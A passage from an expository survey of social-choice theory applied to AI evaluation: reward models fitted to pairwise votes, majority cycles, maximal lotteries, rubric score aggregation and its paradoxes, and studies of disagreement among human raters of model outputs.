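- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can represent it, the scores produce that ranking.

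With unrestricted scores, the Bradley-Terry fit meets the first condition, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda count. It fails the second, because the majorities in the colour example give the ranking blue, red, green, and the fit does not reproduce it. Ge and colleagues prove that linear models can fail both conditions with the Bradley-Terry penalty or any of a broad family of alternatives.

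A model fitted to votes can reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how with an example that needs only one rater. Suppose answers have two features, and the rater's value for an answer is the second feature plus half the first.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
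| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose the rater prefers A to C and C to B, and the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1. A is about one point ahead of both other answers on the first feature, so weight on that feature makes the two votes for A much more probable. B and C are almost identical, so getting their order right hardly reduces the penalty. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature and ranks C below B.

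With one rater, we could avoid the problem by letting the weights grow. When raters disagree, large weights increase the loss because they produce confident predictions that many votes contradict. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights bounded even if the developer sets no limit.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible models, whether polynomials of any fixed degree or neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Linear models do satisfy it, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point evenly in every direction of the feature space. Even then, they can contradict the majority preferences when those preferences are consistent with one another. Real comparisons are unlikely to be spread this evenly, since language models tend to produce clusters of similar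 answers.

These theorems show that reversals are possible but don't show that they are common in trained reward models. Large panels are also seldom unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the condition more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reversal would then give the lower reward to an answer that is better on every principle.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality:

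1. Count how many other answers each answer beats by majority.
2. Keep only the rankings that the linear model can represent and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Give first place to the answer with the most wins among those that some remaining ranking puts first. Fill second place in the same way, and continue down the list.

The rule meets both conditions. It also puts an answer first whenever a majority of raters rank it first, and a winner never loses its place because a rater moved it up. But the rule requires the majority's choice on every pair, and real datasets cover only a small fraction of pairs, so Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majorities from samples. Oddly, two panels that separately produce the same ranking can produce a different one when we pool their votes.

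### How common majority cycles are

In the colour example, at least one ranking agrees with every majority, but no ranking can when the majorities form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these votes, each answer's score would have to be log 2, or about 0.69, above the score of the answer it beats. These three differences would add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

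Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no cycle. If three raters each rank three answers, and every ranking is equally likely, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so on average almost seven of those sets form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more raters, the chance of avoiding cycles shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows, even if some answers are more popular than others, provided that the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

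In this theorem the number of answers grows, although Dong and colleagues describe the result as being about growing numbers of raters. In the same model, if the list of answers is fixed and no two are equally popular, adding raters has the opposite effect and makes cycles rarer, because the majority on each pair becomes more likely to favour the more popular answer.

The model also assumes that raters draw their rankings independently and share only a sense of the answers' general popularity. Raters who agree on what makes an answer good would produce fewer cycles, and a cycle among bad answers doesn't matter if we only want the best one. However, Liu and colleagues show that an answer that beats all the others by majority also becomes rare as answers are added, though more slowly. With three raters, the probability that such an answer exists is roughly proportional to one over the square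 root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers makes one about a tenth as likely.

A reward model whose features don't distinguish two answers gives them the same score, which can hide a cycle in the preferences. Dong and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, more detailed features reduce the error from grouping different answers together but can expose more cycles that no set of scores can fit. In their experiments, which included three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

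### Choosing by lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the Borda count with a maximal lottery, which gives each answer a probability instead of a rank. A lottery is maximal if an answer drawn from it wins, on average, at least half the votes against an answer drawn from any other set of probabilities.

If one answer beats all the others by majority, the lottery gives it a probability of 100%, as with blue in the colour example. In Dong and colleagues' circle, each answer gets a third. Suppose instead that A beats B by 80% to 20%, while B beats C and C beats A, both by 60% to 40%. The lottery then gives A and B 20% each and C 60%. C gets the largest share because the only answer that beats it, B, loses heavily to A.

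Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the lottery's chances of picking the other answers. The lottery also has the best possible worst-case guarantee on rater satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem in which each rater has a private satisfaction between 0 and 1 with every answer and votes according to the Bradley-Terry model, where η measures how sharply votes respond to differences in satisfaction. When η is large, the best achievable average satisfaction is at most about η/2 times what the lottery delivers, and no rule that sees only one comparison per rater can guarantee a better ratio. For the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio is at least about η and could be as high as a multiple of η².

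A language model can implement a lottery by varying its answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that raters prefer to another model's, approximates a maximal lottery. Liu and colleagues argue that this preserves minority views, but it does so only when no answer beats all the others. In the colour example, the two people who rank blue last would get blue every time.

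A lottery's main drawback for somebody who wants a ranking is that it doesn't provide one. It doesn't order the answers with zero probability, so it would be of little use to a buyer who can't afford the winner. Near-copies can also change the probabilities.

### Penalties that imitate other voting rules

A developer who wants to keep ordinary scores can change the penalty instead. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed two penalties that imitate other voting rules and still work with standard training methods. One imitates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. In the colour example, the order blue, red, green contradicts 4 of the 15 votes, while the Borda order of red, blue, green contradicts 5, so the Kemeny rule puts blue first.

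An and colleagues' Soft Kemeny penalty is close to 0 if the scores agree with a vote and close to 1 if they don't, however large the difference between the scores. They prove that as the transition between 0 and 1 gets sharper, the fitted order approaches the best Kemeny ranking that the model can represent. But a nearly flat penalty is harder to train with, because if the scores put a pair far apart in the wrong order, a small correction barely reduces the penalty and training may leave the mistake in place.

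The evidence for the other penalty, Soft Copeland, is weaker. The proof shows that it finds the majority's choice on any pair considered alone. The ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty does that too, but it produces a Borda count when it fits many pairs together. In simulations, Soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner when the majorities were clear, but did so less reliably when they were close.

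An and colleagues tested both penalties only on simulated votes over five to nine options, each with its own unrestricted score. They also say that the Bradley-Terry penalty and the linear version of Kemeny satisfy Pareto optimality, but Ge and colleagues show that both can violate it in linear models. It is therefore unclear how much of the advantage would remain in a real reward model.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

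Raters can supply some of the missing information by choosing between "slightly better" and "much better". In the college example, suppose 80 users find the answer without the grant slightly better, and 20 find the answer with it much better. The answer without the grant would win a plain vote by 80 to 20. The labels show that the minority has more at stake, but not how much more. If "slightly" counts as 1 and "much" as 3, the answer without the grant still wins by 80 to 60. If "much" counts as 5, that answer loses by 80 to 100.

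Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" again depend on each rater's thresholds, now for the gap between two answers. Suppose one rater thinks A is 25 points better than B but calls it only "slightly better", because they reserve "much better" for gaps above 30. Another thinks B is 15 points better than A and calls it "much better", because their threshold is 10. If "slightly" counts as 1 and "much" as 2, B wins by 2 to 1, although the total gap favours A by 10 points. Plain votes would have produced a tie.

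A rater's overall severity still cancels out, but the raters now need a common unit, so that "much better" means the same gap for everyone. They would have to learn this unit by practising on pairs of answers and comparing their estimates of each gap, because training them to recognise a grade of 3 wouldn't teach it.

Halpern and colleagues mention two other ways to learn how strongly raters feel. If every rater makes only one comparison, an indifferent population can produce the same votes as one split between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions about how preferences depend on an answer's features, two comparisons per rater are enough to distinguish these cases. The time a rater takes to decide can also indicate the strength of a preference, but people read at different speeds, so an evaluator would have to calibrate the times for each rater.

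## Theorems on combining rubric criteria

A rubric adds points for accuracy to points for tone, so its criteria need a common unit, just as raters' scores do. Whoever writes the rubric sets that unit by assigning the points, but for some views of quality, no assignment of points ranks the outputs correctly.

### The usual score

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, use a formula that is typical of weighted rubrics:

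score = (points for merits present − penalties for faults present) / (total points available for merits)

Negative results count as 0. The earlier lesson plan, whose activities miss the target skills, scores 19/25, or 76%. A 10-point fault would lower this to 9/25, or 36%. If a rubric lists only faults, the score starts at 100% and falls in proportion to the penalties.

The cut-off at 0 can hide differences between plans. A plan that earns 10 points and loses 12 for faults ties at 0 with a plan that has the same faults and earns nothing, although the first is better on one criterion and no worse on any other.

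Scores also depend on what happens when a judge can't decide whether an answer meets a criterion. Autorubric can leave the criterion out for that answer, or give it no credit or partial credit. If the judge can't tell whether the activities build the target skills and the criterion is left out, the plan above scores 19/19, or 100%, so an unclear plan scores higher than one that clearly fails the criterion.

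Adding points assumes that a criterion is worth the same amount whatever the rest of the answer is like. It also lets an answer make up for almost any fault with enough merits.

### When a sum can represent quality

Suppose a careful judge ranked every possible combination of results on the criteria from best to worst. Adding up points for each criterion can reproduce that ranking only if the ranking satisfies preferential independence. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to decisions with multiple criteria, Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that under this condition, results that two options share must not affect which one is better. People who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish violate the condition, because their choice between two meals with the same main course but different wines depends on what the main course is.

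Rubrics can violate it too. Suppose a user asks for the dose of a medicine, and the rubric gives 10 points for the right dose and 3 for detail. Detail improves a correct answer, but it makes a wrong one more convincing and therefore worse:

| Answer | Judge's ranking | Original points | Points after the repair below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, detailed | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Right dose, brief | 2 | 10 | 10 |
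| Wrong dose, brief | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong dose, detailed | 4 | 3 | −3 |

Changing the 3 to another number can't help, because detail would have to be worth more than zero in the first two rows and less than zero in the last two. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame such failures on badly chosen criteria. Here we can replace "detailed" with two criteria, 3 points for detail that supports the right dose and −3 for detail that supports a wrong one. The scores then match the judge's order until the cut-off at 0 ties the last two answers. The formula no longer has to account for the interaction between dose and detail, but the grader now has to consider the two together.

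The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that when at least three criteria matter, independence is also nearly sufficient for the existence of points that reproduce the judge's ranking. The remaining conditions are that the ranking is complete and free of cycles, no criterion is infinitely more important than another, and the scales are fine enough that a change on one criterion can exactly offset a change on another. The points are then unique apart from the choice of unit and zero points. The psychologist David Krantz and co-authors later gave an algebraic version of the theory.

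Rubric scales are rarely that fine, and on short scales independence does not guarantee that points can reproduce a ranking. Suppose accuracy and completeness each have grades 0, 1 and 2, and write (2, 0) for an answer with top accuracy and no completeness. A judge prefers (0, 1) to (1, 0), so the first step in completeness must be worth more than the first step in accuracy. The judge also prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1), so the second step in completeness must be worth more than the second step in accuracy. The two steps in completeness must then be worth more than the two steps in accuracy, but the judge prefers (2, 0) to (0, 2). No points can reproduce all three preferences, yet Bouyssou and Pirlot give a full ranking of the nine combinations that contains them and satisfies independence.

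If the number of combinations is finite, a complete ranking has an additive score exactly when it contains no contradiction of this kind, however many comparisons the contradiction involves. No fixed list of checks covers rubrics of every size, but for any particular rubric, a computer can search for suitable points by linear programming, a standard method for problems made up of linear inequalities.

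### What a weight means

A weighted average is an additive score in which every step on a criterion's scale has the same value. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Decision Models*, give an example in which this is too restrictive. Student A has marks of 5 and 19 out of 20 in two courses, B has 20 and 4, and C has 11 and 11. A teacher who values consistency might rank C first, but no weighted average does. C beats A only if the first course has more than 57% of the weight, and beats B only if that course has less than 44%.

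Unequal steps solve this problem. If we add the square roots of the marks, early points count for more than later ones, and the third student wins with 6.63 against 6.60 and 6.47 for the other two. A pass/fail criterion has only one step, so its author can't reward balance this way.

The weight of a criterion is the value of moving from the bottom of its scale to the top. Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore call it a critical mistake to set weights by asking which criterion is "more important". For example, accuracy deserves more weight in a rubric where its lowest grade means "contains dangerous errors" than in one where it means "contains a misspelt name", even though accuracy is equally important in both.

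A large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence on the ranking either. Bouyssou and colleagues describe a course in which the final exam counts for 70% and the mid-term for 30%. If the final is so easy that nearly everyone does well, almost all the differences in students' overall grades come from the mid-term. Likewise, a safety criterion that every model passes has no effect on their order, whatever its weight.

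### Rankings without agreed weights

Without declared weights, a rubric can rank one answer above another only when the first Pareto dominates the second. Four pass/fail criteria give 16 possible patterns of results, and dominance ranks 54% of the pairs of different patterns. With 14 criteria, it ranks only 3.6%. Dominance would rank a larger share of pairs of real answers, because good answers tend to pass many criteria together, but most of a long rubric's ranking would still depend on its weights.

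Partial knowledge of the weights can settle more pairs. ResearcherBench, a set of questions about AI research that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test their toolkit, has about 14 criteria per question, with weights from 1 for a "nice-to-have" to 3 for a core finding. Suppose we trust the range but not the individual weights. If X passes four criteria that Y fails, and Y passes one that X fails, X's lead is smallest when X's four criteria each weigh 1 and Y's weighs 3, and largest when these weights are reversed:

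| Criteria only X passes | Criteria only Y passes | Smallest lead for X | Largest lead for X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 12 − 1 = 11 | X is ahead under all allowed weights |
| 4 | 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 12 − 2 = 10 | Depends on the weights |

Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, generalize this calculation. They call X necessarily at least as good as Y if X's smallest possible lead over Y is zero or more, and possibly at least as good if its largest possible lead is zero or more. A decision maker compares a few whole options instead of stating a range of weights, and the method considers every additive score that agrees with those comparisons.

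One such comparison can settle the second row of the table. If the developer judges that passing the first two of X's four criteria is at least as good as passing both of Y's, then X leads by between 2 and 10 points. The lead is at least 2 because X's other two criteria are worth at least 1 point each.

More comparisons can add pairs to the necessary ranking but never remove them, as long as some additive score fits all the comparisons. If none does, Greco and colleagues' method finds the smallest set of comparisons that the developer would have to withdraw. The developer may have made a mistake, or may hold a view of quality that no sum can represent, as in the dose example.

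A necessary ranking leaves some pairs unranked, which makes it awkward as a leaderboard. But a reader who accepts the set of allowed weights can accept the order of the pairs it does rank without choosing among those weights.

### Criteria as voters

We can also treat each criterion as a voter who ranks the answers. The mathematician Kenneth May did this in 1954 to explain how one person's preferences can be circular. Someone who prefers whichever option is better on most criteria can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as in Condorcet's paradox.

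Circles can arise even from a sensible attempt to ignore noise. Bouyssou and colleagues give an example with three students and three courses, in which a difference of one mark is too small to matter:

| Student | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| B | 11 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 |

A ranks above B because their only significant difference is A's two-mark lead in the first course. By the same reasoning, B ranks above C because of the second course, and C ranks above A because of the third, so the rankings form a cycle. An evaluator who compares LLM judges' scores one criterion at a time and disregards small differences could also get a cycle.

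Arrow's theorem applies if the criteria supply only rankings, at least three answers can appear in any order on each criterion, and every combination of those orders is possible. Every rule that meets the theorem's other conditions then has a dictator, a single criterion that overrides all the others.

A weighted pass/fail rubric avoids this result because, as with pass/fail raters, two grades are too few to express every order of three answers. The difference between two answers' points depends only on which criteria rank one above the other, so the rubric satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. It meets the remaining conditions as long as no criterion outweighs all the others combined and nothing changes the total afterwards.

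For criteria with more grades, philosophers disagree about whether the theorem matters. Thomas Kuhn had written that scientists choose between theories by considering their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem then rules out any acceptable method of choosing, unless the criteria provide more than rankings. Morreau replied that a criterion such as simplicity can't rank a given set of theories in every possible order, because the theories' content fixes which is simpler, and that a method therefore doesn't need to work for the reverse order.

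Morreau's point also holds for a fixed set of answers, since nobody can change which of two texts is longer. It is less reassuring for a developer who will apply one rubric to thousands of new answers, because those answers may combine strengths and weaknesses in almost every possible way.

Okasha's exception is more useful. If a point means the same on every criterion, we can add points without violating Arrow's conditions, just as we can with raters who share a unit. Criteria are also easier to make comparable than raters, because one rubric author can decide how much completeness a gain in accuracy is worth, whereas each rater has private thresholds. Two authors may still weigh the criteria differently, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them is right.

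### Two stages, two winners

When several raters use the same rubric, someone has to combine their verdicts across both raters and criteria, and the order of these steps can determine the winner. Suppose five raters choose the better of X and Y on three criteria:

| Rater | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Rater's overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
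| 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 4 | X | X | X | X |
| 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Majority | X | X | X | Y |

X wins every criterion by three to two, but Y wins the vote on overall choices by three to two. This is the Ostrogorski paradox, named after Moise Ostrogorski, who discussed related problems in party politics at the turn of the twentieth century. In an election with the same pattern, a party would win even though a majority of voters opposes its position on every issue.

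Plain averaging avoids the paradox. Averaging by criterion gives X 60%, because X wins 60% of the verdicts on each criterion. Averaging by rater also gives X 60%, because X wins a third of the verdicts from each of the first three raters and all of the verdicts from the other two. Majority voting gives a different answer because it discards the margins, so a rater who prefers Y on two criteria out of three counts as much as one who prefers X on all three. If we write 1 for X and 0 for Y, each majority is a median, so taking medians at an intermediate stage can cause the same paradox.

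Rounding has this effect too. In an example by Nermuth (1992), in *Two-stage discrete aggregation*, two students each take four exams in five subjects, with 1 as the best grade and 5 as the worst. The university rounds each subject's average to a whole grade, with halves rounded in the student's favour, and then averages and rounds the five subject grades:

| | Grades of 1, 2 and 3 | Average of all 20 grades | Rounded directly | Average of subject grades | Rounded in two stages |
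|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 6, 10 and 4 | 1.90 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Second student | 13, 5 and 2 | 1.45 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |

The second student has much better exam grades but gets the worse overall grade. The first student's subject averages are all 1.5 or 2.5, so rounding improves every one of them. The second student averages 1.75 in three subjects, and rounding makes those averages worse.

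Nermuth considers rules that leave a unanimous grade unchanged, treat all inputs equally and never lower the result when an input improves. He proves that if each stage must return a grade from the scale, the overall grade depends on how we group the inputs, unless the rules use only the lowest and highest input grades. On a pass/fail scale, the only rules that avoid this dependence are to give an overall fail whenever any input is a fail, or an overall pass whenever any input is a pass.

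The theorem doesn't apply to averages because they can fall between grades. However, averaging across raters first and averaging across criteria first are certain to give the same result only if every rater grades every criterion, all the raters' scores use the same weights, and nothing alters the scores between the two stages. The cut-off at 0 can break the last condition. Suppose two raters give X totals of −20% and 60%, and both give Y 25%. If we apply the cut-off to each rater's total first, −20% becomes 0 and X leads by 30% to 25%. If we average first, Y leads by 25% to 20%.

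Autorubric's panels of LLM judges can take a majority vote on each criterion before adding the points. This can also change the order, as in the following example with three judges and three equally weighted criteria:

| | Passes on criterion 1 | Passes on criterion 2 | Passes on criterion 3 | Score from majorities | Average of judges' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 100% | 67% |
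| Y | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 67% | 78% |

The better method depends on why the judges disagree. If the criterion is factual, such as whether the answer names the right drug, and the judges err independently, the majority is probably right and the dissenting verdict should not lower X's score. If the judges have different thresholds for a criterion such as clarity, two passes out of three suggest a borderline answer, and the average preserves that information.

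### Faults that nothing can offset

A developer may not want good writing to compensate for dangerous advice. The usual formula can prevent this if the penalty for a fault is at least as large as the total available points, because an answer with that fault then can't score above 0.

A gate makes such a rule explicit. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn a written rubric into a fixed series of calculations before the judge sees any answers. The calculations can include gates that cap or veto a score. For example, one step might combine factuality and completeness, and the next might cap the result if the judge flags the answer as unsafe.

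A cap violates preferential independence. If unsafe answers can score at most 20%, two unsafe answers that would otherwise get 90% and 40% both get 20%, while two safe answers with those scores keep them. A developer who considers all unsafe answers equally unacceptable would want these ties. A cap is less suitable for comparing early models that produce many unsafe answers, because it hides which of those answers are worse.

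The threshold rule makes serious faults decisive without creating such ties. Aleskerov, Chistyakov and Kalyagin (2010), in *Social threshold aggregations*, study it for voters who grade options on a common scale, but it works in the same way for equally important criteria. On a scale of 1 (bad), 2 (average) and 3 (good), the option with the fewest bad grades ranks first. If two options have the same number of bad grades, the one with fewer average grades ranks higher. Their example has 13 voters, here replaced by 13 criteria:

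| Number of criteria | Grade of X | Grade of Y | Grade of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of grades | 27 | 28 | 23 |
| Number of bad grades | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Y has the highest sum, and Z wins under the threshold rule. X wins if we count criteria, since it beats each of the others on seven of the 13 criteria.

Aleskerov and colleagues prove that the threshold rule is the only one that satisfies three conditions. For a three-grade scale, they amount to the following:

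- Only the number of times an option receives each grade matters.
- An option that Pareto dominates another ranks above it.
- An extra bad grade counts against an option even if all its other grades are good and its competitor's are only average, and the same principle applies to average grades when the bad grades are equal.

For a fixed number of criteria, the threshold rule is an additive score with very unequal steps. With 13 criteria, we can count a bad grade as −14, an average grade as −1 and a good grade as 0. One bad grade then lowers the total more than 13 average grades do. The totals are −84 for X, −59 for Y and −52 for Z, which gives the same order as the threshold rule. A developer who wants serious faults to dominate can therefore keep a points system if the points for different grades are far enough apart.

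Chen and colleagues compared their method with a flat weighted sum of the same criterion judgements on four datasets. Their method gave the exact reference grade more often on all four, by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. It affected the order of answers much less. The rank correlation with the reference grades rose by 0.001 to 0.010 on three datasets and fell by 0.019 on the fourth. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gates, because the method also combines and rounds the other scores differently.

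Strict rules also magnify grading errors. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and these errors are independent. If failing any of 13 criteria sets the score to 0, about 49% of flawless answers would score 0. If only one criterion has this veto, 5% would. An equally weighted sum would lower the average score of flawless answers by only 5%.

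## Studies of human raters of AI outputs

How much averaging distorts a ranking depends on whether raters share thresholds and agree about the order of the outputs. Raters on some panels do both. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people graded model answers, and the grades of any two correlated at 0.939 or higher. An index of absolute agreement, which falls if one rater is stricter than another, was 0.996 for the panel's average. The other panels described here agreed much less.

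### Correcting for strict raters

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to a public OpenAI dataset. Fifteen trained raters had graded summaries of news articles on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 17 versions of language models, from human writers, and from a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences.

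The raters appeared to use different thresholds. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also avoided the ends of the scale, a pattern that was visible because the model estimated separate thresholds for each rater.

T5 had the highest average grade, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback came first, ahead of T5, the news-trained model and the human writers. Models without any such training stayed near the bottom. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

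The dataset's design makes that explanation doubtful. Most raters graded all 19 summaries of every article they saw, so a lenient rater would have raised all the sources' scores by similar amounts. A simpler statistical model with no terms for raters also moved the best human-feedback model up to second place, so part of the change came from rescaling the grades, many of which were 7s. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a joint model, so they computed the corrected scores by fitting each of the 19 sources separately. Each fit determines quality only up to a constant, so comparing sources requires a further assumption. They call their results a proof of concept. The results support the claim that raters use the scale differently more strongly than they support the corrected ranking.

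### Experts and the public on image safety

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compared experts' judgments of AI-generated images with those of 630 people, spread almost evenly over 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person saw 50 of 1,000 images, each with its prompt, and graded from 0 to 4 how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Five experts trained in safety policy had already marked each image safe, unsafe or unsure.

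| Average grade | Women | Men | Black raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the rater | 1.08 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| Harm to others | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

Both gaps shrink by more than half in the second row. If Black raters simply had lower thresholds for each number, each gap should be about the same for both questions. The narrowing suggests that Black and white raters differed in how harmful the images were to them personally, although people may also use different thresholds for the two questions.

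Demographic groups account for only a small part of the disagreement among raters. Agreement within a group averaged about 0.25 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the groups defined by age and ethnicity, Black members of Generation Z agreed with each other the most, but their agreement was still only 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else.

To compare the public with the experts, Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each person's two grades and then used each image's most common grade (the mode). They chose the mode because it is simple, resists outliers and is always a grade on the scale. But on average only about 15 of the 32 people who graded an image chose its most common grade, so the mode usually did not represent a majority.

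The mode can also fall when raters raise their grades. Suppose five raters grade an image's harm as 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the mode is 2. If two of the raters who gave a 2 change their grades to 3 and 4, the mode falls to 0, while the median stays at 2. One image's harm grades can therefore stochastically dominate another's and still have a lower mode.

Rastogi and colleagues report that 25% of images were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to the public. That figure depends on the use of the mode, on taking the higher of two grades, on where "unsafe" begins on the public's scale, and on the choice of images. The researchers deliberately favoured images that divided the experts, and included only 55 of the 2,308 images in the source collection that all five experts had called unsafe. The public could therefore be stricter than the experts on many images but more lenient on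 few. Comparing types of harm is more informative. The public and the experts disagreed most about images showing social bias, many of which the experts had marked safe.

### Whether higher grades mean worse violations

Mishra and colleagues used the same grades to test whether each group's scale tracks severity. In their model, every item has a true severity, and each rater's own perception of that severity rises with it. Higher grades become more likely as perceived severity rises. Unlike the Rasch model, theirs doesn't place the raters' perceptions on a common scale.

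Nobody can observe true severity, so Mishra and colleagues replace it with a reference that labels each item as a violation or not. One reference uses the experts' verdicts. The other uses the grades of everyone outside the group under study, counting an item as a violation if its grade reaches 1, then 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and averages the results. A group that responds to severity should have two properties:

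- Ordering: the higher the grade, the larger the share of violations among the items that receive it.
- Discrimination: violations are more likely than other items to receive any given grade or a higher one.

Monotonic precision area (MPA) measures ordering. For every pair of grades, it takes the share of violations at the higher grade and subtracts the largest share found at the lower grade or anywhere below it. The sum of these differences, divided by the largest possible sum (6 on a scale from 0 to 4), is the MPA. In this example, rater B's grades of 1 and 2 are in the wrong order:

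| Share of violations at each grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 4.0/6 = 0.67 |
| Rater B | 10% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 90% | 3.2/6 = 0.53 |

Weighted recall area (WRA) measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a rater gives a randomly chosen violation a strictly higher grade than a randomly chosen non-violation, so ties count against the rater.

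The two metrics detect different faults. In simulations, shifting some of the raters' grades downwards reduced WRA but hardly affected MPA. When raters instead gave mild items a 0 and severe items a random higher grade, MPA fell sharply and WRA barely changed. Kendall's tau behaved like WRA, so it would not have revealed that the higher grades were random.

When experts were the reference for the image data, Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. For example, on sexual images, Latinx raters had an MPA of 0.34 and a WRA of 0.62, compared with 0.45 and 0.64 for white raters. Among East Asian raters' grades from 1 to 3, higher grades did not consistently correspond to more violations. Every ethnic group had its lowest MPA on images showing bias, between 0.18 and 0.21.

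When the other raters were the reference, the Black groups had the lowest scores on both metrics, although their grades had not changed. The metrics therefore measure agreement with a chosen standard, and a low score doesn't show that a group grades badly. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the metrics to exclude groups.

They also analysed 107,620 online comments that a diverse set of raters had graded for toxicity from 0 to 4. Measured against the other raters, LGBTQ+ groups and groups that considered religion important had lower MPA. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two metrics combined.

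Under the model, every rater's perceived severity rises with the same true severity, so all raters perceive the same order and can differ only in their thresholds and error. Mishra and colleagues, however, interpret low scores partly as differences in perception. The image data can't show whether perception differed. Each of the 30 groups supplied only about one grade per image, from about 20 people who graded different images, so a group's MPA could be low because its own members used different thresholds.

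### Grading against comparing

Comparisons remove a rater's overall severity, so a conflict between grades and comparisons might reveal how much severity matters. In the best-known study of such conflicts, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, some raters graded answers from 1 to 7 and others compared the same answers in pairs. The two methods gave different verdicts on about 60% of the 500 pairs, but most of these differences involved a tie:

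| Verdicts on a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same under both methods | 40.6% |
| Tie under one method only | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Coarse grades would produce many of those ties. The study also can't show that individuals contradict themselves, because the 13 people who graded were not the 13 who compared. Agreement was modest even among people using the same method. One person's comparison matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie.

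Whether people compared or graded answers could still affect which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues used an AI judge's grades to improve one version of a small model, and its comparisons to improve another. When people compared answers, the version based on comparisons gained 11.2 percentage points over the original model and the version based on grades gained 5.3. When people graded answers, the gains were almost equal, at 4.3 points for the version based on comparisons and 5 for the version based on grades.

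In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) had 90 people read stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human writers, grade them from 1 to 5, and also estimate the chance that one source was a better writer than another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected people to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to have no preference between human stories and the largest model's. The estimates matched all five expectations, but the grades matched only two.

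This is weaker evidence against grades than it seems. The average grades put the four models in the expected order, though two of the three differences between adjacent models were too small to be statistically significant. The only result that went against expectations was that people rated human stories below the largest model's. A tie was expected because an earlier finding showed that people couldn't tell the two kinds of text apart, but that doesn't mean they like them equally.

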